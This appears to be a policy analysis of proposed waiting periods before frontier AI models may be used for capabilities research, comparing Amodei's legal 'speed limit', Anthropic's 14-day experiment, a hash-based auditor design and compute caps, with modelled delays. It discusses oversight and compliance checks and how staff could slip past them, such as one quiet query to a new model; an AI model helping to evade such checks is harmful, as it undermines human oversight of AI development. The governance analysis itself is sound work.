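Kwon and Casper draw a comparison with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic hosts its evaluators voluntarily. METR described pressure to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, and that pressure could be at least as strong for an evaluator who works at the company every day.

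The EU has some of the powers needed for a compulsory version. A company has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, and the Commission can request access to models for evaluation. The Commission could therefore know about a model before the company's staff started using it. Its power to demand access at that point may depend on the same untested question of when a model counts as being on the market.

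## Waiting periods before a new model may do capabilities research

An evaluator who works inside a company can record the day its researchers start using a new model, but can't make them wait. A waiting period would bar staff from using the model for capabilities research for a fixed time after training, though they could still test it and perhaps use it for other work. This would delay the research, whereas reporting rules are meant to produce the capability finding sooner.

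### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's experiment

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law on frontier AI that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He does not want to ban the practice outright. For years Anthropic has used models to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on its chips more efficient, which he considers unremarkable. He worries about a model building its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor then doing the same. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

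A legal limit has to fall somewhere between those cases, and Amodei proposes to set it by time. In the passage that Lifland quotes, he suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before anyone may use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In a nuclear reactor, operators push control rods further in to slow the chain reaction.

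Other parts of the outline also apply before release. Amodei wants risk assessments at the start of training and internal use, which would cover a model's alignment, monitoring and security. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports with approval that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum standard. A state could therefore presumably require a longer wait.

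Anthropic has already adopted a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not apply the model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security staff can use the model during that time, according to a newsletter commentary on the essay (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, so Anthropic could drop it.

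The wording leaves some important cases open. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the company kept adjusting the model's training for weeks afterward. If the 14 days start only when training ends, it is unclear whether researchers could use an early version before then. It is also unclear whether a model has to advance its own lab's frontier or the whole industry's. If it is the industry's, Anthropic might not apply the wait to a model that is its best but trails OpenAI's, even though its researchers would be getting a better tool.

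The legal proposal is narrower than Anthropic's experiment in that it covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so it could miss a series of small improvements. But it may be broader in who it restricts, since it limits what anyone may do with the model, while Anthropic's experiment binds only Anthropic. If a company released a model on the day it finished training, a rival might also have to wait before using it for capabilities research.

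### A version with an auditor

Nineteen days before Amodei's essay, annawang had published a more detailed design on LessWrong. It works as follows:

1. A legislature sets the length of the wait. It might start at 10 calendar days and rise to 90.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends an auditor a hash of each one it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the exact weights.
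3. Until the wait is over, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. After that, the developer may use the checkpoint widely inside the company.

Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so an auditor could later confirm that staff were using the checkpoint that had completed its wait, without holding a copy of the weights. The hash reveals nothing about how the model works, which avoids most of the trade-secret objections that reporting rules face.

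The waiting period runs separately for each checkpoint. If a developer files one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 8 March, a 10-day wait lets staff use the first from 11 March and the second from 18 March. If the developer filed a better checkpoint every week, the best model available to researchers would always have been filed between 10 and 17 days earlier. The wait would also apply to checkpoints from the middle of training, which closes the gap in Anthropic's wording.

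A whole family of models comes under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Comparing against that model, rather than the most recent one, makes it hard to avoid the rule by improving in small steps. If "substantially" meant three points on some scale, and a model at 160 had completed its wait, a developer could use a model at 162 immediately. But a model at 164 would have to wait, although it is only two points better than the one before. A developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt would face a penalty. The rule exempts harmless models by setting a minimum level of capability.

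The design has an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a corrected one that could stop it, the auditor can release that one checkpoint early, solely to deal with the incident. A public body then confirms or revokes the permission.

annawang considered blocking further training during the wait as well, and decided against it. If filing a checkpoint meant stopping work on the next one, developers would file fewer, and testers would see less of how the model was changing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods while training stood still, and the developer could apply them all at once when it resumed. The result might be a larger jump between models, which is harder to prepare for than several small ones.

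One drawback of a waiting period is that by the time a checkpoint has completed it, the developer may have a considerably better one, and the safety tests will have been run on the older version. The rule also needs a careful definition of "training". In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and the developer trains it on the successful ones. The rule would allow this because it is part of training the model's own weights. Having the same model write practice problems for its successor would look very similar on a computer, but it is precisely what the rule is meant to delay.

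Patel would start the clock later, when the public can use the model. According to AdamYedidia's summary in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), he reasons that using a powerful model to build a stronger one is riskier than releasing it, so a company that isn't confident enough to release a model certainly shouldn't use it that way. This argument has some force against a company that withholds a model from customers for safety reasons while its researchers use it every day. But a model can be unsafe to release because it can provide too much information about virology, which is no danger when a trusted engineer uses the model to speed up a training program. Patel's rule would also give a company that had paused releases, as Anthropic has, a strong reason to end the pause early.

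Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a simpler rule with no waiting period, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index. (dprkay's smaller gap came from comparing models with the same dates.) At the recent pace of 29 points a year, five points is about two months of progress, so the rule would at first set researchers back about as much as a 60-day wait, unless Anthropic responded by releasing its models sooner.

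| Proposal | What starts the clock | What the rule blocks | What staff may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legal wait, 60 to 90 days | End of training | Using the model to improve future frontier models | Other work |
| Anthropic's experiment, 14 days | End of training | Research aimed at making future models more capable | Safety and security work, among other things |
| annawang's design, 10 to 90 days | Filing the checkpoint's hash | All internal use except safety testing | Safety testing and further training |
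| Patel's proposal | Public release | Using the model to build its successor | Other work |

### How much time a wait would buy

A 60-day wait does not delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Say that research runs at pace *s*₁ with the old model and *s*₂ with the new one, and that the wait lasts *L* days. The time lost on the next model is

*L* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂).

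If each model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the one before, a 60-day wait delays research by 60 × (1 − 0.8) = 12 days per generation, and a 14-day wait delays it by less than three. Even if the new model doubled the pace, the developer would lose only half the wait. It would lose the full wait only if its staff could do nothing without the new model.

This holds as long as building each generation takes longer than the wait. Once a developer can build a model in 30 days, a 60-day wait keeps its researchers two models behind, and the loss per generation grows. A wait therefore has little effect at first and a larger one as progress speeds up, roughly in line with Amodei's comparison with a control rod.

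Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which follows the same logic in more detail, Lifland finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait kept in place throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks. Gould and Bostock, who used the same group's model, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

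These results are more consistent than they first appear, because a waiting period delays later milestones more. Until AI fully automates research, people still do part of the work, and using a slightly older model slows only the part that AI does. After that, AI does all of it, and new generations arrive so quickly that a model from two months ago is a much weaker researcher than the latest one. The delays also add up from one generation to the next, so superintelligence, the latest of the three milestones, is delayed the most.

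Lifland calls it generous to assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so the real delay would probably be shorter. The figures are also medians of very wide distributions.

The choice of forecasting model matters even more. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one assumption in a variant of the AI Futures model. AI research takes judgement about whether a good experimental score reflects anything of real value. That is hard to measure, so it may be hard to train a model to do it well. If this skill improves at a sixth of the rate that the AI Futures Project assumes for research judgement, the automation of nearly all white-collar work moves 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. That is about five times the delay from a 60-day wait. It isn't clear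 how much delay a wait would add in this slower scenario, because researchers would lose less time on each model, but the developer would go through more models, and so more waits, before reaching the milestone.

Whether four months is a lot depends on the comparison. ronbodkin gives the AI Futures median for automating white-collar work as July 2027, about six months after the wait would start. An extra 3.5 to 5 months would extend that period by more than half. But Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

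Their two results also suggest how long a wait would have to be. With the 60-day wait, each day of waiting adds about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a year's delay would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, since each day of the shorter 14-day wait added more delay (about 2.6 days). annawang quotes a suggestion on a similar scale from the AI Futures Project, that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier should do or assist with AI research.

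### Whether 14 days is worth having

Häggström calls Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If six more generations of Claude bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and no progress happens during the waits, he calculates that the waits would delay that point by 84 days in total. He expects the outcome to be human extinction, and thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems altogether.

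His sum overstates the delay, as he intended, because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of his. The modelling is therefore stronger evidence than his own arithmetic that 14 days is too short to prevent the disaster he fears. Lifland agrees that far more is necessary. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

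Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei holds back because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic alone waited 60 days with each model and lost about four months, a rival would probably reach the same point first. The world would then gain less time than the model predicts, and perhaps almost none. A company might be able to bear a delay of two to five weeks alone without losing its place. Amodei's reasoning is a good argument for putting the longer wait into law, but it won't persuade someone who objects to Anthropic taking part in the race at all.

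The short wait has some value that the modelled delay does not capture. Safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before capabilities researchers can. Amodei's reason for the wait, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), is that even a limited delay gives researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. Lifland calls the commitment "non-negligible" and sees it as useful practice. A company might find during a voluntary two-week trial that its engineers can't tell which jobs the rule covers, and legislators would want to know that before writing a 60-day version.

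### The six-week pretraining delay

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve model-weight security and alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

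Lifland's modelling suggests that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the delay happens once and research continues during it. Staff keep using the best existing models for experiments, and when pretraining starts in January it will include the improvements they have found in the meantime. A 14-day wait that applied to every new model would slow the research itself each time, so it would have a much larger effect despite being a third as long.

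Amodei acknowledges part of this in a footnote, quoted by Slashdot, where he writes that continuing smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland's figure implies that the company would make up well over 90% of the 42 days. The two claims don't quite conflict, since Amodei was presumably thinking of when the next model will be ready, and Lifland of when some later model becomes dangerous. But anyone who took "six weeks" as the time gained before dangerous AI would overestimate it by a factor of about 15 or 20.

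The delay still gives Anthropic time to finish specific work, including highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Moving these staff could slow capabilities research for longer than postponing the training run does, though Lifland's figure for the pretraining delay does not include this effect.

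### Waits compared with caps on computing power

The main alternative to a waiting period is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. The company would regularly publish this breakdown, an auditor would check it, and the company would then shift computing power towards serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year.

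Tadepalli's model of research, in which progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments, helps explain why the effect is so much larger. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves the company with 23% of its former computing power for experiments. 0.23 raised to the power 0.45 is 0.52, so progress falls to about half its former pace even if the researchers are as productive as before. If a waiting period instead reduced research labour by 10%, because staff had a slightly older model, progress would fall by only about 6%. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict computing power for research.

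| Measure | Source | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
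| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power | Larsen and Dean | Rapid self-improvement | About a year |

The table compares a severe cap with fairly mild waits, so it does not show that caps are better in principle. elifland (Lifland's forum name) and romeo, both of the AI Futures Project, compare the policies more evenly in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They distinguish a lag, which allows only models that have reached a certain age to do AI research, from a freeze, which bars any model above a chosen level of ability from doing it. They judge caps "similarly good or slightly better" than lags and freezes, but would ideally combine them. They think the options are close enough that a clear difference in political feasibility should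 decide between them.

On their account, the main attraction of a cap is that it slows research immediately, while a wait has no effect until a developer finishes a better model. The advantage of a lag or freeze comes later, because a fixed share of computing power supports more research each year as models get more efficient at research and companies install more chips. ronbodkin assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, 15% of a company's computing power in a year's time would equal 42% of what it has today, which is most of the way back to the 64% in Larsen and Dean's example. The legislature would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, whereas a lag would become more restrictive without any change to the rule.

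Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to moving computing power. elifland and romeo note that he mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessments. In such a system, a block has the clear advantage of applying to the particular model that causes concern, while a cap slows research equally whether or not the model helping with it is trustworthy. A block also gives the company a reason to make its models safer, because it can spend its computing power as it likes once it has a model that passes.

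Much then depends on how good the assessments are. Amodei also wants to hold back models whose safety has not kept pace with their capabilities. Lifland thinks caps are more promising, and expects unavoidable disputes over which models to block because no one can reliably measure much about their risks. Neither a cap nor a fixed waiting period requires judging whether a model is safe. If Lifland is right about how little can be measured, Hubinger's preferred tool could still be useful without the assessments, as a fixed lag that applies to every new model.

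### Defining capabilities research and checking compliance

A waiting period requires a way to distinguish capabilities research from other work, and no one has found a good one. As part of its plan for the six-week delay, Anthropic is cleaning up its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment. Cleaner data would very probably make the next model more capable too, so it is unclear whether staff could use a new model for this work under the 14-day experiment.

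Anthropic's wording classifies work by its purpose, so the cleaning would seem to be allowed because it is meant to improve alignment. Larsen and Dean look at effects instead, and count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Under their definition, the new model couldn't help with the cleaning. Their test is harder to evade than Anthropic's, which a lab could easily satisfy with a well-chosen project name, but it would keep a new model from some of the safety work that the wait is supposed to favour. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition, and argue that the exact line matters little as long as the permitted work can't advance capabilities much.

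annawang's rule mostly avoids this problem, because it blocks all internal use except safety testing. An auditor would not have to judge whether an engineer's request counted as capabilities research, only whether the engineer was testing the model. The price is that security staff could not use the model to find flaws in the company's own systems, which Anthropic's models have done on a large scale. The developer would also learn nothing from ordinary use during the wait.

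Checking compliance takes detailed records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the fuller version of the compute proposal on its own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask companies to log every job, including which model ran, which account started it, and which research jobs an AI agent launched. They would use the same records to verify a waiting period, since an auditor could search them for capabilities work by any model that had not completed it. They also suggest describing a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had not classed as capabilities research, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were honest.

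Such logs reveal large violations better than small ones, which matters more for a wait than for a cap. A company has to run many chips on the wrong work to seriously break a 15% cap, but a researcher could get around a wait by asking the new model one question about why a training run keeps failing, then having the old model carry out the answer. That exchange might save a month while using very little computing power. An auditor who saw the transcript might recognise the violation, but the proposed logs leave out transcripts for customers and staff whose data the company has promised not to keep.

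Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand determined cheating. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, which is still large compared with a cap of 15%. They also want misreporting to have legal consequences, and suggest that companies start by including the disclosures in the framework they publish under California's SB 53. Anthropic could make its 14-day wait enforceable by including it in its own framework.

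### Ending a wait by date or after a finding

Amodei's and annawang's waits both end on a date, whether or not anyone has reached a conclusion about the model. annawang also mentions the alternative of waiting until the developer has met some condition. The obvious condition here would be a finding on the model's AI research capability.

A fixed waiting period ends on a date that is easy to check and hard to dispute. The developer can plan around that date and gains nothing by rushing its tests. A long enough wait could also result in the finding coming before the research, even if the rule didn't require that order. If the waiting period had started when Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview on 24 February, a 60-day wait would have ended on 25 April, 18 days after the company published its finding. A 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March, allowing four weeks of capabilities research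 before publication.

A fixed waiting period can end before anyone has learned enough about the model. METR had 10 business days to test Mythos 5.1. A 14-day wait contains only 10 business days, so an outside evaluation of that length would fit only if it started on the first day. The behaviour that worried Anthropic most in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared only after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for use. annawang expects problems to become harder to find quickly, especially those involving many agents at once, long tasks or memory, and would therefore lengthen the wait.

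Making the wait depend on a finding would guarantee that the finding came before research use, but it would rely heavily on the developer's judgement of itself. The company would lose research time with every extra day of waiting, so its staff would be under pressure to reach a favourable answer quickly. The rule would also be circular, because Anthropic's findings rest mainly on daily use. If nobody may use the model for research until a finding exists, an honest company might never be able to make the finding and end the wait.

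A rule could set a minimum number of days and also require a provisional finding before they run out. The minimum would remove most of the incentive to rush. The finding could draw on early tests and on safety staff's experience with the model. It would have to state what the developer knew and how sure it was, but it would not have to show that the model was below the threshold.

Amodei's outline already includes an agency that could lengthen the wait and a government power to block internal use, but neither works well without information. An agency that received a finding on day 50 of a 60-day wait could still extend the wait before any capabilities research began. If the finding arrived with the system card some weeks later, the agency would have to take the model away from researchers who were already using it.
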